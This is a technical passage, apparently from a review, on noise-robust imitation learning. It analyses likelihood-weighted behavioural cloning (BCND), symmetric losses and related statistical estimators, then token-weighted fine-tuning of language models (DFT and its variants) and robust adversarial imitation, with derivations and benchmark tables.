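Ghosh and colleagues instead claim in an appendix that the unique minimiser is π = p. They mistakenly measure the distance from the policy to the average label, rather than the average distance from the policy to the labels, which is the expected loss. With a 60/40 split, the expected loss is 0.96 for a policy that copies the split and 0.80 for one that always chooses the majority action. The mistake does not affect their conclusion in that passage, which only requires the most likely action to be the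 right one.

### How much noise the loss tolerates

Ghosh and colleagues call a loss noise-tolerant if training on noisy labels gives a classifier that is as accurate on clean data as training on clean labels would. Their first theorem concerns uniform noise: each label is wrong with probability η, and all k − 1 wrong labels are equally likely. Let R be the average loss on clean data and C the constant to which the symmetric loss adds up. The average loss on noisy data is then

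(1 − η) R + η (C − R)/(k − 1) = constant + [1 − ηk/(k − 1)] R.

When η is below (k − 1)/k, the bracket is positive, so any policy that minimises the clean loss also minimises the noisy one. This holds even if no candidate policy fits the data well.

In imitation, the expert's action serves as the true label. If a slip draws an action at random from all k, it matches the expert's action one time in k, so η = ε(k − 1)/k and the condition becomes ε < 1. With unlimited data, any expert share above zero is enough, because random slips add the same amount to every policy's loss. But slips also multiply the differences in loss between policies by 1 − ε, so the learner needs more data to tell the policies apart. The continuous version of this argument helps explain how BCND could match the expert when almost 53% of the actions were uniformly random.

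Other kinds of noise require stronger conditions. If the error rate varies from state to state but errors are still spread evenly over the wrong labels, the rate must stay below (k − 1)/k in every state, and the best policy must have zero loss on clean data. If some wrong labels are more likely than others, depending on the true label, each must be less likely than the correct one. The proof for this case also requires zero clean loss, as well as an upper limit on the loss, which the mean absolute error satisfies. Zero clean loss is a strong requirement for demonstrations, since the expert would always have to take the same action in a given state.

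Human mistakes also depend on the state, which the last of these theorems does not allow. If the policy is flexible enough to fit each state separately, the short proof above shows that the loss selects the expert's preferred action only if that action is the most frequent one in the state. In the misaligned-gripper state it isn't, so the loss selects the mistake.

Ghosh and colleagues tested three losses on image and text classification, with corrupted training labels and clean test labels. The third loss, squared error, sums squared differences instead of absolute ones. The table gives test accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and Reuters news stories, averaged over six runs. The researchers drew the error probabilities for the uneven noise at random, but kept the correct label the most likely.

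| Data | Loss | No noise | 60% uniform noise | Uneven noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Cross-entropy | 99.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| MNIST | Squared error | 99.2% | 97.7% | 85.1% |
| MNIST | Mean absolute error | 99.2% | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 78.1% | 30.8% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Squared error | 80.7% | 52.6% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean absolute error | 78.1% | 53.3% | 61.4% |
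| Reuters | Cross-entropy | 78.4% | 46.7% | 49.7% |
| Reuters | Squared error | 79.2% | 40.8% | 43.8% |
| Reuters | Mean absolute error | 80.8% | 63.6% | 65.4% |

Mean absolute error was far more robust than cross-entropy on all three. It still lost about 25 points on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise, although the theorem allows up to 90% of labels to be wrong with ten classes. The theorem is about the best possible classifier with unlimited data, and a network trained on 50,000 images can do much worse.

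The loss is also hard to train with. Ghosh and colleagues warn that training is slow because the gradient can quickly become very small, and *L_DMI* (2019), a paper on another noise-robust loss, cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which mean absolute error performed poorly with deep networks. The reason is that own-likelihood weights start small. A new network with 100 possible actions gives each a probability of about 0.01, so every correct action starts with about that weight, and any that starts with a lower probability gets even less weight. BCND largely avoids this problem because its first round is plain cloning with equal weights.

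### The term that BCND leaves out

Statisticians arrived at the same kind of weight while looking for estimates that a few bad measurements could not ruin. In 1995, Michael Windham proposed fitting a model repeatedly, weighting each observation by a power of its density under the current fit. Unlike BCND, his procedure then corrects the fitted parameters for the distortion that the weights would cause even in clean data.

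Ayanendranath Basu and three co-authors built a correction into the measure of mismatch itself in 1998. Their density power divergence, as Basu, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Robust Generalization of the Rao Test*, write it out, compares the density g of the data with the density f of a model:

∫ [f^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β) f^β g + (1/β) g^(1+β)] dx.

The parameter β sets how strongly the likelihood counts. As β approaches zero, the formula becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence that plain cloning minimises. At β = 1 it is the integral of (f − g)². To fit the model to observations x_1, …, x_n, one solves

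(1/n) [sum over i of u(x_i) f(x_i)^β] − ∫ u(x) f(x)^(1+β) dx = 0,

where u is the gradient of log f with respect to the model's parameters. At β = 1, the first term is the gradient of cloning with own-likelihood weights. The second term is the correction, and BCND has nothing in its place.

The correction matters even when the data contain no mistakes. If the observations come from the model, then at the true parameters the average in the first term tends to the integral in the second, and the two cancel. Without the integral, the equation's solution generally differs from the true parameters. *Density Power Downweighting and Robust Inference* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) shows that the equation reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood as the power goes to zero.

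A related method, maximum Lq-likelihood, originally came without the correction. Ferrari and Yang introduced it in 2010, and Qin and Priebe (2016), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing via Lq-Likelihood*, develop it further. It replaces log f with

L_q(f) = (f^(1−q) − 1)/(1 − q),

which gives each observation a weight of f^(1−q). At q = 1 this is the ordinary logarithm. At q = 0 it is f − 1, so maximising it means maximising average probability. Qin and Priebe consider only q above zero, which leaves BCND's weight just outside their range. For q below 1, L_q never falls under −1/(1 − q), so a single absurd observation can do only limited damage, whereas log f can fall without limit. But they point out that the estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the truth with more data, only in a few special cases, such as the centre of a symmetric distribution. Subtracting ∫ f^(2−q)/(2 − q) dx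 from each observation's L_q restores consistency and gives the same estimator as the density power divergence with β = 1 − q.

For discrete actions, the corrected loss at β = 1 is the squared error from the table:

1 − 2π(a|s) + [sum over b of π(b|s)²].

The last term penalises a policy for concentrating on few actions. With this term, the expected loss is smallest when π(a|s) = p(a), so a fully flexible policy copies the mixture, as plain cloning does. The correction therefore doesn't simply repair BCND, because the bias it removes also makes the method choose the majority action. The corrected loss can be robust to mistakes only if the policy cannot represent the whole mixture. For example, a single Gaussian can fit the expert's peak or the scattered errors around it, but not both.

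### What the omission costs on clean data

Suppose every demonstration comes from the expert, whose commands in some state follow a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². Plain cloning recovers both. Now weight the data by a fitted Gaussian with variance v. Multiplying two Gaussian densities with the same mean adds the inverses of their variances, so the next fit satisfies

1/v_new = 1/σ² + 1/v.

The variance v is σ² after the first round, σ²/2 after the second and σ²/k after the k-th. After BCND's five rounds, the standard deviation is 1/√5 of its true value, or about 45%, even though there was no noise to remove.

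More rounds would shrink the policy's variance v towards zero. The expected density of the expert's actions under the policy is 1/√(2π(σ² + v)), with π here the number, and it rises as v falls. With a finite dataset and an unconstrained variance, the average density has no maximum, since a policy centred on one recorded action can become arbitrarily narrow. The corrected objective subtracts half the integral of the squared density, which is 1/(4√(πv)). This penalty grows without limit as v shrinks, and the corrected objective is largest in expectation at exactly v = σ².

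Narrowing the policy does not directly harm a robot that always executes the mean command, but it does harm through the next round's weights. In round two, an expert command 2σ from the mean has a weight of exp(−2), or 0.14, relative to the peak. In round five, the weights come from a policy with a standard deviation of σ/2, so the same command has a relative weight of exp(−8), or 0.0003. BCND therefore gradually discards the expert's ordinary variation as if it were noise.

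The waste grows with the number of action dimensions. A common measure of how much data a weighted fit uses is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this measure, round five uses the equivalent of 60% of the observations for clean Gaussian data in one dimension. With eight independent dimensions, the same number as Ant has, this falls to 1.7%. These calculations assume an idealised learner. Sasaki and Yamashina reached 0.995 of the expert's score on Ant with 50,000 noisy pairs, so that was evidently enough data, though a smaller dataset might not be.

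### Two good ways past an obstacle

The expert's actions can also vary because there is more than one good option. Suppose an expert passes an obstacle on the left 55% of the time and on the right 45%, and both routes are equally good. The policy that gives the expert's actions the highest average probability always goes left.

This does no harm if the robot only ever needs one route. It becomes a problem when the left side is blocked in a way that the demonstrations never showed, or when the task itself calls for variety, as in a simulation of how people drive. The right-hand route is lost mostly at the fork. Once a demonstrator is well to the right of the obstacle, nearly all the recorded actions there continue past it on the right, so they keep high weights. The learner may still be able to finish the manoeuvre even if it no longer starts it.

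Ghosh and colleagues' guarantees also weaken here, because the best policy no longer has zero loss on clean data. At the fork, always going left has a loss of 2 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.9. When the error rate varies between states, their theorem still limits the learned policy's clean loss to ρ/(1 − kη_max/(k − 1)), where ρ is the lowest possible clean loss, k is the number of actions and η_max is the highest error rate. Suppose the dataset consists entirely of forks like this one, with going straight as a third action and an error rate of up to 30%. The limit is then 0.9/0.55, or about 1.64. Choosing among the three actions at random gives a loss of 1.33, so the theorem doesn't rule out a learned policy that does worse than random choice.

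For a Gaussian policy, committing to one side would be an improvement. With left at +1 and right at −1, the plain clone's mean is 0.10, which steers almost straight into the obstacle. Reweighting moves the mean towards the left, but only slowly. The log-odds rule L' = L_data + sinh(L), derived earlier for a Gaussian refitted to two recorded actions, puts the mean at 0.52 in the fifth round. BCND's five rounds can therefore bias the policy against a valid route without settling it on the other. With an exact 50/50 split, the mean stays at zero because both actions always have the same weight.

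### A dial between cloning and the mode

Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021), in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*, use a milder form of the weighting. They replace the logarithm in behavioural cloning with the function L_q above, which they take from Tsallis statistics. This gives each recorded action a weight of π(a|s)^(1−q), so q = 1 is plain cloning. The weights are updated at every step, without rounds or an ensemble.

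For a flexible policy with discrete actions, a given q sharpens the best probabilities to be proportional to p(a)^(1/q). This is equivalent to 1/q rounds of BCND, so five rounds correspond to q = 0.2. By the same rule, the variance on clean Gaussian data settles at qσ² and does not shrink to zero. At q = 0.8, a 60/40 split becomes only 62/38, and the standard deviation stays at 89% of its true value, but a command five standard deviations from the mean gets only 0.08 times the weight of one at the mean. This setting therefore suits data with rare, extreme errors, but it does little about a large group of mediocre demonstrators.

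Kobayashi and Enomoto's experiment was of the first kind. One driver steered an electric wheelchair around a rectangular course in both directions, and each recording ended after a three-second stop in front of a stop sign. The policy mapped a 96 × 96 pixel camera image to a two-dimensional joystick command. The training set had 82 trajectories, with 21,137 state–action pairs, and the test set had 8. In two of the training trajectories, the driver deliberately zigzagged, failed to stop, or both.

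The researchers lowered q from 1 in steps of 0.1, training three times at each value, and measured the ordinary log-likelihood of the test data. Values from 0.7 to 0.9 did about as well as plain cloning, and 0.8 did best. When q was too small, the policy fitted a few actions and treated most of the data as noise. Learning at q = 0.8 was slower at first, probably because most weights were small while the policy was still poor, but it overtook plain cloning about halfway through training.

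On the course, the plain clone's joystick command jittered on the straight, and the wheelchair ran over the stop line. With q = 0.8 it drove smoothly and stopped at the line. A visualisation of the image regions that influenced the command highlighted the stop sign for this policy and a shelf beside the course for the plain clone. These were example drives without success rates, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the contrast. Also, only 2 of the 82 trajectories were bad, so the expert's behaviour was about as dominant as it could be.

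Kobayashi and Enomoto are not sure that some q below 1 always beats plain cloning. When the expert's actions vary widely, or there are many discrete actions, nearly all the probabilities are small, so nearly all the weights may vanish. Moving q back towards 1 prevents this but brings back the sensitivity to noise. They also expect the method to drop some valid solutions when a task has several. They consider this a possible advantage, since a simple network could then learn the rest more easily.

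Tuning q brings back part of the labelling problem. They chose q by its score on the test trajectories, and they describe adding bad driving only to the training set, so somebody had to know that the test drives were good. If the test data had contained the same mixture as the training data, a log-likelihood score would have been highest for the policy that copied the mixture best, which, with enough data, is the policy that plain cloning produces.

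## The same weighting in language-model fine-tuning

A language model is a policy that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then often train it further on written demonstrations, such as maths problems with worked solutions. This second stage, supervised fine-tuning, is behavioural cloning applied token by token. The state is the question plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. Training minimises the sum of −log p over every token in the demonstrated answers, where p is the model's probability for that token given everything before it.

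States recur far less often in text than in robot data. Six operators bring the gripper to much the same place hundreds of times, but hardly any two answers still match after a dozen words. Nearly every state therefore has only one recorded action. A model that could fit each state separately would end up copying every answer, whatever positive weights the tokens had. Real fine-tuning stops long before that, often after one to three passes over the data, and adjusting the parameters to fit one token also changes the model's predictions for many others. The weights therefore affect which tokens the model learns first and which patterns it carries over to new questions.

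### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, introduced Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). They are a different group from the Wu and colleagues who proposed confidence scores. Their loss for each token is

−sg(p) log p,

where sg, short for "stop gradient", marks a factor that the optimiser treats as a constant. This is BCND's weight, except that DFT refreshes it at every training step and uses one model instead of an ensemble. Its gradient is that of the loss −π from the previous section.

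BCND starts with equal weights, whereas DFT's first weights come from the pretrained model and so contain information about language, maths and code that the demonstrations may lack. This changes the expert-dominance assumption, because DFT depends less on which behaviour is common in the fine-tuning data and more on whether the starting model already assigns the right token a high probability.

Wu and colleagues arrived at the loss by comparing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own answers y and follows the average of r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x), where r is the reward. The gradient of plain fine-tuning on a demonstrated answer y* can take the same form:

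∇log π(y*|x) = average over y sampled from π of { 1[y = y*] / π(y|x) } ∇log π(y|x).

The bracket 1[y = y*] equals 1 if the sample matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise. On this reading, plain fine-tuning gives an exact match a reward of 1/π, which is very large if the model assigned the answer a low probability. Wu and colleagues attribute unstable training and poor generalisation to this factor. Multiplying by π cancels it, so every match gets a reward of 1.

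The identity is correct, but it doesn't show that plain fine-tuning is unstable. The model would sample y* with probability π, which exactly offsets the factor 1/π, and fine-tuning doesn't actually sample from the model. The size of an update is easier to judge from the model's raw scores, which it exponentiates and rescales to get probabilities. Li, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that plain fine-tuning pushes the demonstrated token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the push never exceeds 1. With DFT's weight, it becomes p(1 − p).

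| Model's probability for the token | Push in plain fine-tuning | Push in DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Plain fine-tuning makes its largest updates on the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability. DFT makes its largest updates on tokens with a probability near 50%, and its update for a token at 1% is no larger than for one at 99%. Suppose a state has only two possible tokens and training takes very small steps at the same learning rate. Raising the demonstrated token from 20% to 50% then takes about three times as long with DFT as with plain fine-tuning. Raising it to 50% takes 19 times as long if it starts at 1%, and 128 times as long if it starts at 0.1%.

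The weight has to apply to individual tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 would get a weight below one in a billion. When Wu and colleagues tried weighting whole answers, the average score of a small maths model stayed at 15.8%, about where it was before training. Weighting individual tokens raised it to 31.6%.

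### The gains in mathematics

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 problems with worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a large collection of competition and school maths. They tested the models on five sets of maths problems and averaged the accuracy over 16 sampled answers per problem.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
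| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

DFT's lead over plain fine-tuning was largest for the two Qwen models, which were the best at maths before fine-tuning. DFT also did better at code generation with three other Qwen models. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 62.2% to 67.7% with DFT and fell to 54.9% with plain fine-tuning.

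On the smaller Qwen maths model, DFT passed plain fine-tuning's best score within 10 to 20 training steps, or at most about 5,000 examples. That seems too fast for the model to have learned much new mathematics. It more likely became better at applying what it had already learned, and sharpening alone can have this effect. The tests used a sampling temperature of 1, so each token was drawn with exactly the probability the model gave it. If each of 300 tokens has a 1% chance of ruining the solution, only 5% of solutions avoid such an error. Cutting the chance to 0.1% raises this to 74%, even if the most likely token stays the same at every position.

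Hu and colleagues, who proved the sharpening formula for DFT, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same five benchmarks at a temperature of 0.7, sampling only from the most likely tokens that together made up 80% of the probability. The model scored 33.7% before any fine-tuning, 33.9% after plain fine-tuning and 35.9% after DFT. DFT's lead over plain fine-tuning was about 2 points, compared with 13.5 in the original experiment. The two groups also used different amounts of data, learning rates and prompts, so sampling may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a user could perhaps get a good part of DFT's advantage just by lowering the temperature.

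### A feedback loop and two attempts to limit it

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe what happens when the weights follow the model. Examples that the model finds likely get more weight, so it learns them better and finds them likelier still, and training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. Meanwhile the model drifts further and further from where it started. Their remedy keeps DFT's loss and adds a penalty,

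λ KL(π_base ‖ π),

where π_base is the model before fine-tuning and λ is 0.05 in the main experiments. This is the mode-covering direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the penalty opposes the sharpening directly.

The experiments tested this weighting on medical multiple-choice questions with LLaMA-2-7B and on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. LLaMA-2-7B was chosen because, as an older model, it was less likely to have been trained on the material. The table shows average accuracy.

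| Task | Training examples | Before fine-tuning | Plain | DFT | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 10,000 | 31.4% | 33.4% | 29.2% | 42.0% |
| Medicine | 30,000 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 33.1% | 42.0% |
| Medicine | 100,000 | 31.4% | 35.7% | 38.1% | 40.0% |
| Maths | 10,000 | 12.6% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 28.8% |
| Maths | 30,000 | 12.6% | 19.9% | 27.7% | 27.2% |
| Maths | 100,000 | 12.6% | 19.2% | 26.0% | 30.5% |

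With 10,000 medical examples, DFT left the model worse than before. (In a second comparison in the paper, DFT's score is even lower, at 26.0% instead of 29.2%.) With 100,000 examples, it overtook plain fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that DFT learns unfamiliar tokens slowly but does learn them eventually.

The penalty seems to help only when combined with the weights. Adding it to plain fine-tuning lowered the medical score from 33.4% to 31.0% at the smallest data size. It also requires keeping the old model in memory during training, which raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes. A version that trains only a small set of added parameters used 41 gigabytes.

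Zhu and colleagues also tried an anchor that needs less compute, adding α times the plain loss to DFT's. This changes each token's weight from p to p + α, so no weight falls below α. At α = 0.01, a token with a probability of 0.01% gets about a hundred times the weight it would have under DFT. The medical score stayed between 34% and 37% for every α from 0.01 to 10, above all the scores reported for DFT at the smallest data size. Maths accuracy fell from 27.5% to 16.8% as α increased over the same range. A small minimum weight may therefore be enough to prevent DFT's worst failures while keeping most of its gains.

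*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the weight p only for tokens whose probability is below a threshold τ, and gives all others a weight of 1. The best threshold in its experiments was about 0.7. At that threshold the rule is hardly different from DFT, since a token with a probability of 1% still gets a weight of 0.01 and no weight is more than about 1.4 times DFT's. With the threshold weights alone, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 63.9% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 64.4% for DFT and 60.7% for plain fine-tuning. The complete method scored 70.5%, but it also uses solutions written by a larger model and rewards for correct answers.

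### Weights from the frozen starting model

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids the feedback loop by computing each token's probability once, with the model as it was before fine-tuning, and using it as the token's weight throughout training. This takes one extra pass over the data, and the old model doesn't need to stay in memory.

Hu and colleagues show that, with such fixed weights, the best policy in a given state is proportional to p_data · p_prior, the product of each action's share of the data and its probability under the frozen model. With evolving weights, the target after k idealised steps is p_0 · p_data^k, where p_0 is again the starting model. The two targets agree at k = 1 and differ after that.

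Suppose the demonstrations continue a common phrase with token A 60% of the time and token B 40%, while the starting model gives A 30% and B 70%. Plain fine-tuning would give A 60%. With frozen weights, A gets 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28), or 39%, and stays there. With evolving weights, A's probability would be 39% after one step, 49% after two, 59% after three and 76% after five. In this idealised calculation, frozen weights preserve the starting model's preference for B, while evolving weights let the majority in the data override it.

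Measurements of DFT suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions and sorted the tokens of 64 held-out answers into five groups by their original probability. During training, the probabilities of the most favoured groups rose to nearly 1, while those of the least favoured fell towards zero. The idealised formula allows even a small initial probability to recover, but in real training a token at 1% gets almost no update of its own, and updates for the favoured tokens change parameters that it shares with them. The model's initial preferences can therefore strengthen before the data correct them.

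The weights also changed quickly. Early in training, the correlation between a token's original probability and its current one dropped to about 0.8, with an average gap of about 18 percentage points. Wang and colleagues then tested whether any fixed set of weights would help. They froze models that had already had some DFT training and used them as references to weight the data for a fresh model. A reference trained on as few as 2,000 examples gave clearly worse results than the untouched pretrained model, and a reference with enough training gave worse results than the evolving weights. The benefit evidently comes from the information learned in pretraining, not just from keeping the weights fixed.

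Hu and colleagues measured this sharpening. With DFT, entropy, which is low when a model concentrates on few tokens, fell sharply. The probability of the most likely token rose rapidly, and the divergence from the starting model grew much larger than with plain fine-tuning. One way to measure the downside is to let a model attempt each problem several times and count how many problems it solves at least once. The next table compares this count with single-attempt accuracy. Wang and colleagues allowed 16 attempts, and Hu and colleagues allowed eight.

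| Study and model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Plain | DFT | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Single attempt | 21.0% | 23.5% | 35.9% | 39.7% |
| | Solved at least once | 64.1% | 55.5% | 53.9% | 68.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | Single attempt | 29.9% | 23.2% | 36.4% | 36.7% |
| | Solved at least once | 66.4% | 55.0% | 57.4% | 63.8% |
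| Hu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Single attempt | 33.7% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 38.7% |
| | Solved at least once | 61.1% | 57.5% | 49.8% | 59.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | Single attempt | 42.7% | 36.4% | 42.1% | 48.6% |
| | Solved at least once | 63.3% | 56.3% | 58.5% | 66.0% |

In all four comparisons, the number of problems the model solved at least once was lower after DFT than before any fine-tuning. DFT made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but the model no longer solved some that it had previously solved by luck. Plain fine-tuning also reduced the number of problems solved at least once, so the evolving weights are not the only cause. Frozen weights beat DFT on both measures every time, but the number solved at least once still fell below its starting level in two of the four comparisons.

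Weighting by raw probability favours easy tokens, such as the second half of a common word, over a reasonable choice among several good options. Wang and colleagues therefore offer a second rule, which adds the frozen model's probability for the demonstrated token to those of all tokens that are no more likely, and keeps the token only if the total is at least 0.5. If four candidates have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their totals are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the rule would keep either of the first two and drop either of the others. With this rule, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 40.7% on single attempts and solved 69.6% of problems at least once.

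Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning, Hu and colleagues' method, also takes its weights from the frozen model, but first gives that model the correct final answer. A token then gains weight if it makes the correct answer more likely. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B this reached 42.7% and 64.7% on the two measures, higher than ordinary frozen weights, but on Qwen3-8B-Base it scored slightly lower than they did. Because the method needs the correct answer, it no longer weights by likelihood alone. In another test of fixed against evolving weights, Hu and colleagues let the answer-informed weights follow the model during training, which lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 32.9% to 29.8%.

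### An unlikely token may be the lesson

All of these methods give less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Li and colleagues point out that the model may be uncertain about such a token, in which case the demonstration supplies what it lacks, or it may favor a sound alternative, in which case the demonstration is noisy. Neither plain fine-tuning, which corrects the model strongly on these tokens, nor DFT, which corrects it weakly, distinguishes between the two cases.

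Many unexpected tokens are correct but teach the model nothing useful. When Wu and colleagues looked at the tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT, they found mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". A writer could have put these differently without changing the mathematics. Ignoring them does little harm and may let the model learn the steps that matter in its own phrasing. This could be another reason DFT works well in mathematics.

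DFT did worse than plain fine-tuning at teaching new facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, plain fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that DFT reinforces what the model already predicts, and they recommend plain fine-tuning for teaching facts. Other groups later found several more cases in which plain fine-tuning did better.

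| Task and model | Study | Before fine-tuning | Plain | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B, 10,000 examples | Zhu and colleagues | 31.4% | 33.4% | 29.2% |
| Code, LLaMA-2-7B | Zhu and colleagues | 20.3% | 26.4% | 19.8% |
| Code, Qwen3-4B-Base | Li and colleagues | 39.7% | 45.7% | 40.0% |
| Code, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Wang and colleagues | 51.8% | 43.9% | 42.2% |
| Maths, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gan and colleagues | 36.0% | 34.4% | 32.4% |

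The last row is an average over the six benchmarks that Gan and colleagues report. In the first three rows, plain fine-tuning improved the model, while DFT barely improved it or made it worse. In the last two, both methods made the model worse, DFT slightly more so.

On code, DFT beat plain fine-tuning with the Coder models but lost with LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen3-4B-Base, so the results don't divide neatly into DFT for reasoning and plain fine-tuning for knowledge. How much the starting model already knows explains more of the pattern, since LLaMA-2-7B was weak at both code and medicine. But there are exceptions. Qwen3-4B-Base scored higher on code before fine-tuning than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (39.7% against 26.4%), yet in the experiments of Li and colleagues DFT beat plain fine-tuning on the weaker model, by 32.8% to 30.2%. The training data probably matter too. If they contain little that a model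 doesn't already know, training on the tokens it finds most surprising may do more harm than good.

Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test on LLaMA-2-7B with the medical questions. They trained on only half of the tokens, either those to which the frozen model assigned the highest probability or those to which it assigned the lowest. Training on the likely half gave an accuracy of 30.6%, below the 31.4% that the model had before training. Training on the unlikely half gave 35.7%, above the 33.4% from training on all tokens. For this model and task, the useful information was mostly in the tokens that weighting by the model's own likelihood suppresses.

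Yet weighting every token by its frozen probability, almost the opposite rule, reached 35.8% accuracy in the same experiment. Perhaps one rule helps by teaching new facts and the other by disturbing old ones less, but single accuracy figures can't separate these effects.

A model that spreads its probability over many tokens is unsure and may need the demonstration, whereas one that puts nearly all of it on a different token from the demonstrated one is in conflict with the demonstration. The method EAFT uses this difference by weighting each token by the entropy of the model's prediction, so that the model learns mainly where it is uncertain. In mathematics, Wang and colleagues found that EAFT did not reproduce DFT's gains. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it scored 23.1%, compared with 23.5% for plain fine-tuning and 35.9% for DFT. On code with Qwen3-4B-Base, Li and colleagues measured 42.1% for EAFT,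 between DFT and plain fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues propose intervening after training instead. Their method, SCALE, freezes the result of plain fine-tuning, then learns how strongly to apply the fine-tuning changes at each token by making the model's predictions less uncertain. It can also apply the changes in reverse. SCALE's reported averages are higher than DFT's on all three models in both maths and code. However, the researchers chose the best of 42 settings using the test benchmarks themselves, so the margins are probably too large.

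Entropy cannot resolve the hardest case, in which the model is confident and wrong. Suppose a programming library has renamed a function since pretraining. The model gives the old name a probability of 97% and the new name 0.1%, and the demonstrations use the new one. Likelihood and entropy weights cannot distinguish the new name from a typing error in a line of code the model knows well. Unlike most typing errors, the new name recurs across many demonstrations, and plain fine-tuning can learn from that repetition. With frozen likelihood weights, each occurrence counts for only a thousandth of a full example, however often the name appears.

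The experiments also don't show how well any of these methods handles bad demonstrations. The main comparisons measure accuracy after fine-tuning on existing collections of answers. They don't include a known share of wrong solutions, as Sasaki and Yamashina did with slips in robot control, so a gain could come from ignoring errors, ignoring wording or sharper sampling. Wrong solutions written by people or other models also tend to contain plausible mistakes. The starting model may assign a high probability to a mistake that many students make, and that mistake would then get a high weight from the first update.

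## The symmetric-loss argument in adversarial imitation

BCND and DFT weight a recorded action by the probability that a policy gives it. RIL-Co, the method of Tangkaratt and colleagues, uses a classifier instead. It builds on adversarial imitation, best known from GAIL. The learner acts in the environment, and a classifier learns to tell its state–action pairs from the demonstrators'. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then rewards the policy for pairs that the classifier mistakes for demonstrations, and the two steps repeat. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) presents GAIL as a remedy for the way policies trained by plain behavioural cloning drift into unfamiliar states, since GAIL's learner trains in the states that its own errors lead to. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the original GAIL classifier gave high scores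 to the learner's pairs, but most current implementations give them to the demonstrators'. This section follows the current convention.

In the ideal case, training stops when the classifier does no better than chance, which requires the learner's density ρ_π to equal that of the demonstrations. If the demonstrations are mixed, their density is ρ' = αρ_E + (1 − α)ρ_N, so the learner copies the mixture, as plain cloning does.

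Suppose 60% of the demonstrations are expert behaviour (α = 0.6) and the learner already copies the expert perfectly. Expert behaviour then appears in both the demonstrations and the learner's data, while the non-experts' mistakes appear only in the demonstrations. The best classifier therefore scores these mistakes highest, and the reward pulls the learner back towards them.

### Adding non-experts to the other side

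Tangkaratt and colleagues change what the classifier has to separate. Its positive class is still the demonstrations, but its negative class becomes

λρ_N + (1 − λ)ρ_π,

a blend of non-expert behaviour and the learner's own. Mistakes now appear on both sides, so making them is no longer a good way to pass as a demonstrator.

Let g(s,a) be the classifier's score and ℓ its loss. For a positive class P and a negative class Q, the balanced risk is

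R(g; P, Q) = ½ E_P[ℓ(g)] + ½ E_Q[ℓ(−g)],

where E_P is the average over P. Each class counts for half, however many samples it has. The classifier minimises this risk for the two classes above, and the policy maximises it.

The theory also assumes that the learner's density lies somewhere on the line between the two groups:

ρ_π = κρ_E + (1 − κ)ρ_N, with κ between 0 and 1.

So κ is the learner's own expert share, and the share of expert behaviour in the negative class is b = κ(1 − λ). Lemma 1 states that, for a symmetric loss with ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = c,

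R(g; ρ', λρ_N + (1 − λ)ρ_π) = (α − b) R(g; ρ_E, ρ_N) + (c/2)(1 − α + b).

The risk on the right is the clean one, for a classifier that separates experts from non-experts. To prove the lemma, collect the terms for each group. Expert pairs have a share α of the positive class and b of the negative class, so they contribute

αℓ(g) + bℓ(−g) = (α − b)ℓ(g) + b[ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g)] = (α − b)ℓ(g) + bc.

Non-expert pairs contribute

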